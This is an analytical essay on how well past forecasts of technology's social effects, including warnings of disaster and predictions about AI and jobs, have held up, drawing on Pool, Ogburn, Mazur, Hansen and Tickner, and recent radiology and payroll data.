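Social-effect forecasts are harder to score than capability forecasts because the scorer has to establish a cause. Pool accepted this difficulty, writing that "postdiction is almost as hard as prediction". For example, many Americans moved out of city centres after the telephone arrived, but they also bought cars, and the government built roads and supported mortgages. To credit a forecast that the telephone would spread cities out, a scorer has to decide that fewer people would have moved without telephones, which nobody can observe.

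*What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997), a lecture on Pool's work, describes his example of three possible outcomes with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Pool said that he would predict the third and also predict that he was wrong, because there was a 60% chance of one of the others. Someone who did this many times would be wrong more often than not, as the forecasters in Wise's sample were, even if they had judged all the odds correctly. If forecasters don't state their probabilities, readers can't tell from a low success rate whether they expected to be wrong or were sure of being right.

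### Ogburn and the 1937 report

The sociologist William Ogburn of the University of Chicago made the most serious early attempt to predict social effects systematically. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) describes him as research director of the project that produced *Technological Trends and National Policy* in 1937, the US government report that Howard criticises for missing radar, antibiotics and computers. Ogburn's interest came from his theory of cultural lag, which holds that laws, habits and institutions adjust more slowly than technology and that social problems arise in the meantime. If the problems come from the delay, early warning of an invention's effects would give governments time to prepare. *The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away* (Kim and Solovey, 2022) connects the theory to Ogburn's concern about machines replacing workers.

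The report named thirteen inventions that deserved attention. Several became very important, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and artificial fibres. Others had much smaller effects than Ogburn's group expected, such as petrol made from coal, aircraft that could climb and land steeply, and crops grown in trays of liquid.

The best social forecast in the 1937 report *Technological Trends and National Policy* was a question about the mechanical cotton picker. William Ogburn asked whether the machine would send the South's surplus workers into the cities of the North and West. Farmers mechanised the cotton harvest in the decades after the Second World War, and millions of southerners moved to those cities. The forecast is still hard to score, because Ogburn didn't answer his question, many people left before the machines arrived, and historians still disagree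 about how many the machines displaced and how many left for better wages or to escape segregation.

The report's famous omissions of radar, penicillin and nuclear power had different causes. British and American engineers were already working on radar in 1937, but in secret. Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, but nobody had yet purified it well enough to treat patients. Ogburn's group could have found out about both by asking the right people, though the radar engineers might have refused to answer. Nuclear power depended on the splitting of uranium atoms, which chemists in Berlin discovered only at the end of 1938, so nobody could have told the group about it.

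The case of uranium also weakens one of the report's main arguments. Ogburn's group thought people could usually anticipate an invention's effects because many years pass between the first work on it and its widespread use. Television and plastics did take many years, but less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission in Berlin and the bombing of Hiroshima.

People have retold the report's failures carelessly. In a talk quoted by Isegoria, the novelist Frank Herbert said that President Roosevelt had appointed a "Brain Trust" in 1933 to work out the next 25 years of technology, and that it missed transistors, antibiotics, atomic power and the Second World War. The Brain Trust was a group of policy advisers. Herbert may have been thinking of the 1937 report, which was about technology, so there was little reason for it to forecast a war.

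#### Aviation and the birth rate

In 1946 Ogburn published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which considered how aeroplanes would change 21 areas of life, including religion, crime, farming and the family. It forecast that aviation would probably reduce the number of births slightly. Ogburn believed that some families had put off having a child to afford a car, and he expected some to do the same for an aircraft. Caslon Analytics quotes the sociologist Daniel Bell expressing astonishment at the forecast about births.

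Each step of this argument was plausible by itself. But the forecast depended on ordinary families owning aircraft, which they never did, so they never had to pay for them. American births rose from about 3.4 million in 1946 to 4.3 million in 1957, for reasons unrelated to flying. Even if many families had bought aircraft, nobody could have detected a "slight" fall in births against an increase of that size.

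According to a comment under *Futurism's Track Record*, writers predicted for decades before the First World War that airships would capture cities and sink navies. These forecasts failed because the political effects depended on details such as the strength of the frame and the drag of the wind, which people who wrote about war and politics had no reason to study.

### Predictions about the internet

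Researchers at Elon University and the Pew Internet Project collected several thousand predictions about the early internet, made between 1990 and 1995 by people including engineers, executives, journalists and critics. ibiblio compares the collection to Pool's study of the telephone, and Janna Quitney Anderson turned it into a book in 2005. In *Why Predictions Matter*, Anderson notes that many people who predict a technology's consequences hope to profit from it, while others want to help society make better choices. The profit motive is a reason to expect many optimistic forecasts in a collection of published statements.

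Nobody seems to have scored the whole collection systematically. Doing so would be valuable because the predictions predate most people's use of the internet and the collectors were not looking only for blunders. But a scorer would face the same problems Pool did. For example, the astronomer Clifford Stoll, one of the critics in the collection, wrote in *Newsweek* in 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and he ridiculed the idea that people would shop online. In the same article, he complained that the internet was full of unedited information and that users could not tell what to ignore. A scorer could rate Stoll as badly wrong or ahead of his time, depending on which sentences they extracted.

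The collection helped to inspire a 2004 survey of experts, and one of the survey's statements shows how hard it is to score a forecast with several parts. The statement, as given by Elon University, was that by 2014 the internet would make people's social networks far larger and that this would enhance trust in society. The first part is at least arguable. As for the second, about a third of Americans told the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, that most people can be trusted, and this share did not rise over the decade. The designers of the 2004 survey had deliberately combined several claims to provoke discussion, and said that the statements did not represent their own beliefs. It would therefore be unfair to count the failure against them, although experts who agreed with the whole statement were wrong.

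According to Elon University's history, early hopes and fears about the telephone also matched later ones about the internet almost exactly, from grassroots politics and flexible working to new communities and the loss of privacy. This may be because both technologies let people communicate at a distance. Or people may attach a standard set of hopes and fears to any new medium, in which case the forecasts are little help in predicting how a new medium will differ from earlier ones.

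An older forecast about e-mail shows that a forecast's accuracy can depend on when it is checked. According to Caslon Analytics, the US General Accounting Office said in 1981 that e-mail would put two-thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. The Postal Service employed more people in 2000 than in 1981, so the forecast was wrong even about the direction of change. Soon afterwards the number of letters began to fall, and it has since dropped by more than half. The Postal Service has still lost far fewer than two-thirds of its workers, partly because it delivers parcels that people order online.

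### Social scientists against simple models

A forecasting tournament avoids many of these scoring problems because the forecasters commit to numbers in advance. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports the results of two tournaments run by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and a large group of colleagues. They asked teams of social scientists to forecast changes in American society, including political polarisation, life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender bias.

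The organisers gave each team several years of past data. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts, each consisting of monthly values for the next year. Six months later, the organisers supplied new data and held a second tournament, in which 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts. They then compared the errors with those of three simple statistical methods:

- the historical mean, which predicts that each future value will equal the average of past values
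- a random walk, which in effect predicts that the latest value will persist
- a linear regression, which extends a straight line through the past data

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these methods or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams tended to be more accurate if they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, had members from several disciplines, used simpler models, and relied on past data.

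The result about expertise differs from Wise's, possibly because the tasks differed. Grossmann's experts had years of measurements to work with, and knowing a subject includes knowing how quickly its measures usually change. An American writing in 1900 about the social effects of aircraft had no such data, so expertise could help less.

The tournaments are only indirect evidence about technology. None of the questions were about the effects of a new device, and most social measures change so slowly that a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat over a single year. The first tournament also began in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic made past data less useful. The results still undermine the idea that earlier forecasters failed only because they lacked modern social science.

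Simple methods, such as extending a trend in a straight line, also become less reliable over longer periods. *What we got wrong*, a review of failed foresight by the European Union's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), gives the example of a 1983 article on the future of marriage. According to the article, if married American women aged 25 to 44 kept joining the workforce at the pace of 1960–1980, their participation rate would match the 97.1% rate of married men in only fifteen years. The actual rate levelled off well below that, so a straight-line forecast that would have been good for 1984 would have been poor for 1998.

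### The shortage of scored forecasts

There is very little systematic evidence. Wise's study is one researcher's count of American predictions, and it ends with 1940. Pool examined one technology. Ogburn's forecasts are well known, but people mostly discuss only a few of them, and nobody appears to have scored the Elon and Pew collection as a whole.

Specialists in technology forecasting have mostly defined their subject as the technology itself. The definition in the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* covers invention, timing, performance and the rate at which a technology spreads, but leaves out its effects on society. Even for technology alone, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* describes assessments of long-term accuracy as "almost non-existent" and finds perhaps two earlier publications with data on forecasts more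 than 25 years ahead. Mullins did include economic forecasts, which had the lowest success rate in her study, but predicting economic growth is different from predicting how a particular machine will affect society.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for large studies of old long-range forecasts and found it difficult to learn much of value from them. He commissioned Mullins's study himself and found its results hard to learn from too. Some of his reasons apply especially to forecasts of social effects. One forecast from 1983 said that large farms run for absentee owners would not account for "a significant number" of farms by 2000. Without a definition of "large" or "significant", a scorer can't score this forecast even with perfect farm statistics. He also found that the people behind the best-known forecasting exercises had apparently never gone back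 to check them, which makes him doubt that they had much incentive to be accurate.

Other results are more favourable but have similar weaknesses. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports on Paul Crabtree's 2007 review of the book in which Wells predicted motorways and spreading cities. Crabtree judged about 80% of the predictions at least partly right. This is far better than Wise's sample would suggest, but "at least partly" is a generous standard, and people still read Wells's forecasts largely because so many of them were good.

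The evidence points in a fairly consistent direction, but nobody has a reliable percentage for how often forecasts of social effects succeed. The evidence also combines hopeful forecasts, such as world peace, with warnings of disaster. The two may not fail equally often, so the combined record may be a poor guide to how much to trust warnings.

### Why effects are harder to foresee than devices

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) is the classic account of why actions have results that nobody intended. Merton named five sources: people lack knowledge, make errors, care so much about an immediate result that they overlook later ones, follow values that require an action whatever its consequences, and make predictions that change what happens. His account was not specific to technology, but it fits many of the forecasts above. In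 his forecast about family aircraft, for instance, Ogburn seems to have made the error of assuming that what happened with one machine would happen again with another.

#### Uses that nobody designed

People often find uses for an invention that its makers never considered. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* presents the economist Nathan Rosenberg's view that contemporaries failed to imagine the effects of inventions such as the laser. Rosenberg often told a story that lawyers at Bell Labs were at first unwilling to patent the laser because they saw no use for it in telephony. Lasers now carry most long-distance telephone and internet traffic through glass fibres. They also read the prices in supermarkets, so a forecast of the laser's effect on work would have had to consider cashiers.

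By 1967, seven years after the first laser, the uses were easier to see. Kahn and Wiener forecast that lasers would be used for communication, measuring, cutting and welding, among other things. This forecast was one of the best-rated on their list, but it did not cover how those uses would affect work or daily life.

#### Effects that appear only at mass adoption

Some effects of a technology appear only when many people use it. Around 1880 there were about 49,000 telephones in the United States, roughly one for every thousand people. Too few people had one at home for anyone to make a living selling things to strangers by telephone. By 1948 there were 30 million, and telephone selling later became a large industry and a common nuisance. A careful study of telephone users in 1880 would have found no trace of it. Early users also tend to be richer and more interested in the technology than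 later ones.

#### Responses by people and governments

Richard Gatling said in 1877 that the rapid-fire gun he had invented would let one man do the fighting of a hundred and so largely remove the need for large armies. That would follow if an army needed a fixed amount of firepower, but it needs more than its opponent, and the opponent could buy machine guns too. In the First World War, countries mobilised more than 60 million men and gave them far better guns than Gatling's.

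Governments can also respond by changing the law. In the 1960s American officials expected airlines to buy hundreds of supersonic airliners. Concorde did carry passengers at twice the speed of sound, but people on the ground hated the noise, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Airlines operated only 14 Concordes, and most business travellers kept crossing the Atlantic on slower aircraft. A forecaster in 1960 could have predicted this only by knowing how people would react to sonic booms and how much influence they would have on Congress and regulators.

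#### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast about society can change the behaviour of the people it describes. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become increasingly concentrated while workers grew poorer. Socialists spread this prediction, workers who heard it organised trade unions, and the unions slowed the process Marx had described. The prediction's failure is therefore poor evidence that his reasoning was wrong, although his reasoning may still have been wrong.

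A forecast can also help make itself come true. If a telephone company predicts that everyone will have a telephone, investors may lend it the money to lay the wires. A comet's path is easier to forecast in this respect because forecasts don't affect it.

#### Knowledge that does not exist yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some forecasts of society are impossible in principle. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he gave an argument that runs, in outline, as follows:

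1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The 1937 report is a good illustration, because a correct forecast would have required knowing that uranium atoms can split, which chemists discovered more than a year later.

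Popper's argument has a limited scope, as he partly acknowledged. He thought social scientists could still predict what will happen under stated conditions, such as how a price rise will affect sales. People can also predict a discovery without knowing its details. In 1908 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had helped to explain radioactivity, wrote that atomic power could thaw the frozen poles and turn the world into a garden. He was right that atoms contained a huge store of usable energy, though nobody knew then how to release it. His forecast of the effects was much less accurate, partly because the method physicists later found required scarce materials and expensive plants.

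#### Collingridge's dilemma

If a technology's effects become clear only after many people use it, governments will struggle to decide when to regulate it, a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government could easily change the technology but does not know which changes are needed. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In 1900, when cars were rare, an American city could easily have restricted where people drove, but it had little reason to. By 1930 cars were common, and people had chosen homes and jobs they could reach only by car.

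The dilemma is a matter of degree. People foresee some effects early, as they did with the cotton picker, and governments sometimes reverse an established technology, as most countries did with leaded petrol. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes a society can still correct without too much difficulty once it discovers them, and watching for those mistakes from the start. This is sensible advice for most social effects because it requires little foresight, but it assumes that people will still be able to correct the first serious mistake after it happens.

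## How often were warnings of disaster wrong, and how often were disasters missed?

Collingridge's advice depends on people recognising a serious mistake in time. Warnings could help with that, unless most of them are wrong. The studies of social-effect forecasts can't settle how many are wrong, because they count hopes and warnings together. A count of warnings has to distinguish four outcomes:

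| | Serious harm comes unless someone acts | No serious harm comes, even if nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone heeds a warning, or many people make it | True warning | False alarm |
| Neither happens | Miss | Justified silence |

The columns describe what would happen without precautions. If engineers warn that a dam will burst and the owners strengthen it in time, the warning was true even though the dam held.

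The argument from failed forecasts depends on two rates from this table. The false-alarm rate, as used here, is the share of warnings that were false alarms, and the miss rate is the share of serious harms that were missed. A high false-alarm rate would be a reason to discount new warnings, while a high miss rate would mean that an absence of warnings is no sign of safety.

Lists of famous errors don't show how often warnings were wrong or how often disasters were missed, because they include only the false alarms or only the missed disasters, not all the warnings or all the disasters. Fifty false alarms would be 98% of the warnings if there were 51 in total, but only 5% if there were 1,000.

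Even careful people raise mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new technologies would cause a disaster. If scientists warn about nine of those 10 and also 5% of the 990 harmless ones, they give nine true warnings and about 50 false alarms. About 85% of their warnings are false, although they miss only 10% of the disasters. For the same reason, doctors avoid screening everyone for a rare disease, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains. The scientists' warnings would still be useful, because each one raises the estimated chance of disaster from 1% to about 15%.

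The two errors also differ in the harm they do. A National Academies volume cites Talbot Page, who argued in 1978 that a regulator needs to know how harmful each error would be as well as how probable it is. One harm of false alarms is that people stop responding to warnings. In 2011, a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. Schneier (2012), in *The Problem of False Alarms*, quotes a writer who believes that residents had learned to ignore tornado sirens because too many had been needless.

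### Russell, Kennedy and Ehrlich

In February 1958 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, gave humanity an even chance of existing in forty years, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958). In October 1961 he told the crowd at a London rally that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year. Asked about this in Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963), he replied that humanity might well become extinct before the end of the century. "Speaking as a mathematician", he put the odds at "about three to one against survival".

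That is a 75% chance of extinction by 2000, which gives a Brier score of 0.56, worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%. His figures are also hard to reconcile. Even odds over forty years imply a risk of about 1.7% a year, and three-to-one odds against survival until 2000 imply about 3.6% a year, but the remark at the rally suggests more than 50% in a single year.

Russell seems to have had better grounds for expecting a nuclear war than for expecting extinction. In the same interview he estimated that a war would kill, at the very least, half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Western Europe, but most of humanity lived elsewhere. The Cuban missile crisis came almost exactly a year after the rally, and Russell thought the world had been "extremely lucky". Even at a 2% annual risk of nuclear war, the chance of reaching 2000 without one would have been about 46%.

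President Kennedy made a more cautious forecast at his news conference of 21 March 1963. He said that if the test-ban talks failed, "there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel had probably built one by 1970, and India tested a device in 1974, bringing the total to seven. There are nine today.

Kennedy gave this warning to explain why he wanted a ban on nuclear tests. Governments signed a partial ban that August and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. Sweden gave up its weapons programme, and American pressure helped to stop Taiwan's and South Korea's in the 1970s. Some countries would have chosen not to build nuclear weapons anyway, because of the cost or because an ally protected them. So his warning was probably partly true, but nobody knows how many nuclear powers there would have been if he and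 his successors had done nothing. Under Mullins's rules, the warning wouldn't count as a forecast because Kennedy said "may".

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. Famines in that decade killed a few million. He also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but the rate fell.

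The revised edition of 1971 moved the date to "the 1970s and 1980s". *False Prophets of Doom*, published after Ehrlich's death in March 2026, attributes that wording to the first edition, which hides that he had extended his deadline by ten years.

Paul Ehrlich's defenders reply that his forecasts were early, or that many people did starve. The *New York Times* obituary called the forecasts "premature". Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) rejects that description, citing 1.1 million famine deaths in the whole of the 2010s. Ehrlich himself claimed, in a letter quoted in Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism*, that at least 200 million people had starved since 1968. But he counted deaths from chronic hunger over more than 35 years, and hunger also killed many people before 1968.

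The other reply is that people prevented the famines, mainly through the green revolution, in which farmers adopted high-yielding wheat and rice. Ehrlich conceded in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* that it had succeeded better than he expected. That would be a good defense of a conditional warning like Kennedy's, but Ehrlich's forecast was still wrong, because he had said that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

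### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a different kind of claim from Ehrlich's book, though lists of failed prophecies often include both. Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years (by 2072), and that a sudden decline in population and industry would probably follow.

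The Limits to Growth included a table estimating that, if use kept growing exponentially, known reserves of gold would last nine years and those of petroleum twenty. Critics who call the book a failure usually cite this table, because neither ran out. But the table also gave 29 years for gold and 50 for petroleum if reserves were five times as large, so it is a stretch to read the shorter periods as predictions. Economists such as William Nordhaus made a better objection at the time, which was that the model gave too small a role to prices and new technology, which lead people to find more of a scarce material or do without it.

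Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data matched the book's "standard run", in which industry and then population decline during this century. Gaya Herrington found in 2021 that the data were closer to two other scenarios. One assumes larger resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. The scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so neither comparison tests the predicted collapse. A forecast of endless growth would also have matched much of the data. As of 2026, this warning can't be counted as either right or wrong.

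### Early warnings that governments ignored

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency report, is the opposite kind of list. It covers the histories of 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans).

Asbestos is the best-known case. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931 and did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. That year, epidemiologists projected that mesothelioma, one of the cancers that asbestos causes, would kill about 250,000 men in Western Europe over the next 35 years.

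The agency's second volume, published in 2013, includes a chapter by Herbert Needleman and David Gee on lead in petrol, a danger that people recognised at the start. In 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned the next year that poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. A government committee found no good reason for a ban and asked for further studies, which the government never carried out. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

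According to PreventionWeb, the 2013 volume attributes some of the delays to companies that hid or ignored evidence and others to scientists who played down the risks. Five of its cases instead show the benefits of acting quickly.

These cases count against governments, but Deane and Henderson's warnings were right. Henderson's warning counts as a successful forecast when assessing the argument from failed forecasts, because newspapers reported it widely and the harm followed. The damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer is a better example of a harm that nobody foresaw. Chemists first made CFCs for refrigerators in 1928, and the first clear warning came in 1974.

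The agency's cases also do not show how reliable early warnings were in general. Historians who start from a known disaster and search backwards will usually find somebody who worried about it. To judge whether a sensible reader in 1898 should have believed Deane, one would need to know how many other substances inspectors worried about in those years and how many proved harmless.

### The search for false alarms

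The 2001 volume included no examples of false alarms. Its editors had asked industry for cases of unnecessary precaution and received none that they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency later acknowledged the gap, and Hansen and Tickner tried to fill it in the second volume with *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), which drew on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

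They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from four publications. They then checked each case against the conclusions of international scientific bodies, or of national bodies and journal articles if no international review existed. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. The verdicts were:

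| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precautions could create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions.

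Precautions against swine flu killed people in 1976. That January, a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killing one. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions, and scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of a rare nerve disease that affected one in 100,000–200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million others. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases of the disease and six deaths. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what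 scientists knew at the time.

Hansen and Tickner studied government action, so their figure of four out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate for warnings. For the same reason, they did not count the vaccine scare as a false alarm. A count of false warnings would include it, because large studies found no link with autism. Not all 11 cases without government action were false alarms, though. One was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The false-alarm rate is 5% if only the four agreed false alarms count, and 68% if every case except the 28 real risks does.

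The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that Hansen and his colleagues had called risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. He said they had, for example, treated cautious upper limits in regulations as true values and uncertain statistical associations as known causes. By these criteria, he argued, even a risk that doesn't exist could count as real. He seems to be right about at least some cases, such as monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that is on the list of real risks but that food regulators generally consider safe.

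Hansen and Tickner's sample is also unrepresentative, because they started from warnings that critics already considered false. Such a sample should contain far more false alarms than a random one. If Hansen and Tickner's verdicts are even roughly right, the critics were often wrong about the warnings they listed, but this doesn't show how many other warnings were false.

### Warnings that prevented the harm

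A true warning can look false when people act on it and prevent the harm. Hansen and Tickner found that ozone depletion had been called a false alarm. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production worldwide. In 2009 Paul Newman and other atmospheric scientists simulated a world without these limits and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

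Ozone is an unusually clear case because scientists could measure the damage as it began. In 1985 they reported a seasonal hole over Antarctica that earlier models had not predicted, so Molina and Rowland had, if anything, underestimated the danger.

The year-2000 computer fault is much harder to classify. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so many systems would be unable to distinguish 2000 from 1900. Some people predicted power cuts, bank failures and worse. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by the usual estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

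Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small firms that prepared little for the year 2000 bug also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had corrected. The bug was real, and in Sheffield an uncorrected computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, giving about 150 of them wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. The warning of many scattered failures was probably true and the warning of general collapse probably false, but the comparison between countries is too rough to show how much of the spending was necessary.

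### Small probabilities and missing observers

A warning can also look false even though the forecaster correctly judged the disaster unlikely. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave many dangers a 10% chance each, counting every one that didn't happen as a false alarm would give a false-alarm rate of about 90%. Ehrlich said "will", Russell gave odds of three to one and Kennedy said "may", so marking all three as wrong ignores how confident each of them was.

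Dismissals should be judged as carefully as warnings. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said about 10%. A chain reaction was achieved three years later. A contributor to the discussion of *Failures in technology forecasting* notes that Fermi may still have been well calibrated.

Warnings of human extinction pose a further difficulty, because anyone alive to score them will find a false-alarm rate of 100%, whatever the risk was. If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of losing their whole population within a century, about 500 would still have historians at the end of it, and all of those historians would find that every past warning of extinction had been wrong. If the chance were only 1%, historians on about 990 planets would find the same.

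Philosophers disagree about whether surviving is evidence that the risk of disaster was low. Some say it is not, because a survivor could not have observed anything else. Others reply that a person in 1963 who was unsure whether the risk was high or low should have lowered her estimate on reaching 2000, since she was more likely to survive until then if the risk was low.

The difficulty is much smaller for disasters that leave many survivors. A war with the casualties that Russell gave as his minimum would have left more than two billion people alive, and some of them would have recorded it. The absence of a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 is therefore fairly ordinary evidence about the risk. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long would have been less than 2%, so the record counts strongly against a risk that high.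 It counts only weakly against a risk of 1% a year.

### Rates from a list of warnings

The most useful false-alarm rate comes from a list of controversies that Edward Lawless published in 1977, before scientists had settled many of them. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur used later research to judge 31 health warnings from the list, dating from 1948 to 1971. According to a review of the book in *Resources*, 18 were valid and 13 were not, which is a false-alarm rate of 42%. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample, the uncertainty range would be about 26–59%.

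This sample was not random, because Lawless chose warnings that had become public controversies. Mazur may also have left out cases that were hard to judge. An apparent summary of his research grant on Grantome mentions more than 40 case studies. People can also judge the same case differently. *Resources* describes the 1959 alarm over weedkiller on cranberries as false, whereas Hansen and Tickner consider it unsettled.

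Even so, more than half of these warnings were right, which is better than Wise found for predictions in general. Mazur also found that true warnings were more likely than false ones to come from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions, rather than from government officials or campaigners, and to appear when the news contained few other health scares. The amount of publicity did not distinguish true warnings from false ones. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT is an exception to the patterns in source and timing, since she wrote as a journalist and her book appeared soon after the cranberry alarm and the thalidomide disaster.

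The 42% does not apply to warnings of global catastrophe. Mazur's cases were mostly ordinary hazards, such as drugs and chemicals, which scientists could study in animals or in people who had already used them. A scientist who warns of an unprecedented catastrophe has no earlier examples to study, and nobody has scored a comparable list of warnings about such catastrophes.

There is no reliable miss rate for either kind of harm. Mazur started from warnings, so his sample contains no disasters that came without one. The European Environment Agency chose many of its cases because governments had failed to act. To calculate a miss rate, someone would have to list every serious harm that new technologies caused in some period and check which ones people had warned about.

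## How well have people predicted the effects of AI on society?

Forecasts about AI are a useful addition to this record because many of them are recent, give a date and concern things that people measure. People who follow the subject often say that AI's capabilities arrive sooner than forecasters expect and its social effects later. If they are right, readers should adjust forecasts of capabilities to earlier dates and forecasts of social effects to later ones.

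### Jobs

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. A doctor recalls in The New Republic that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that neither of the two well-known researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

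The ten years have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Hinton made a capability forecast and based career advice on it. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. But even software that read every scan perfectly might not have made radiologists unnecessary, because they also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and the American public insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed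 physician does the final reading. AI tools have also made scans cheaper and faster, which is one reason radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

The advice could have done harm. Specialist training in radiology takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would have had no new radiologists from about 2022, in the middle of that rise in demand. The doctor in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

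In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They thought computers might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two, and said that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated, though their well-known figure is often quoted as such a forecast. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged by hand whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on the skills each one requires, and classed an occupation as high risk if its estimated probability of computerisation was above 70%.

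Frey and Osborne's 2013 model estimated which occupations computers could take over, so it isn't refuted by the more than 20 million jobs the United States has added since then. Its ranking of occupations is a better test, and that ranking has proved inaccurate. The model gave writers and application developers about a 4% probability of automation each, but language models now do a good deal of both kinds of work.

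In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Nobody can score the warning until 2030, and it will be hard to score even then because he said only that this "could" happen. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that he has since argued that AI may also expand some kinds of work.

The most detailed evidence so far comes from American payroll records. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no sign of job losses across the economy. But they find that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap.

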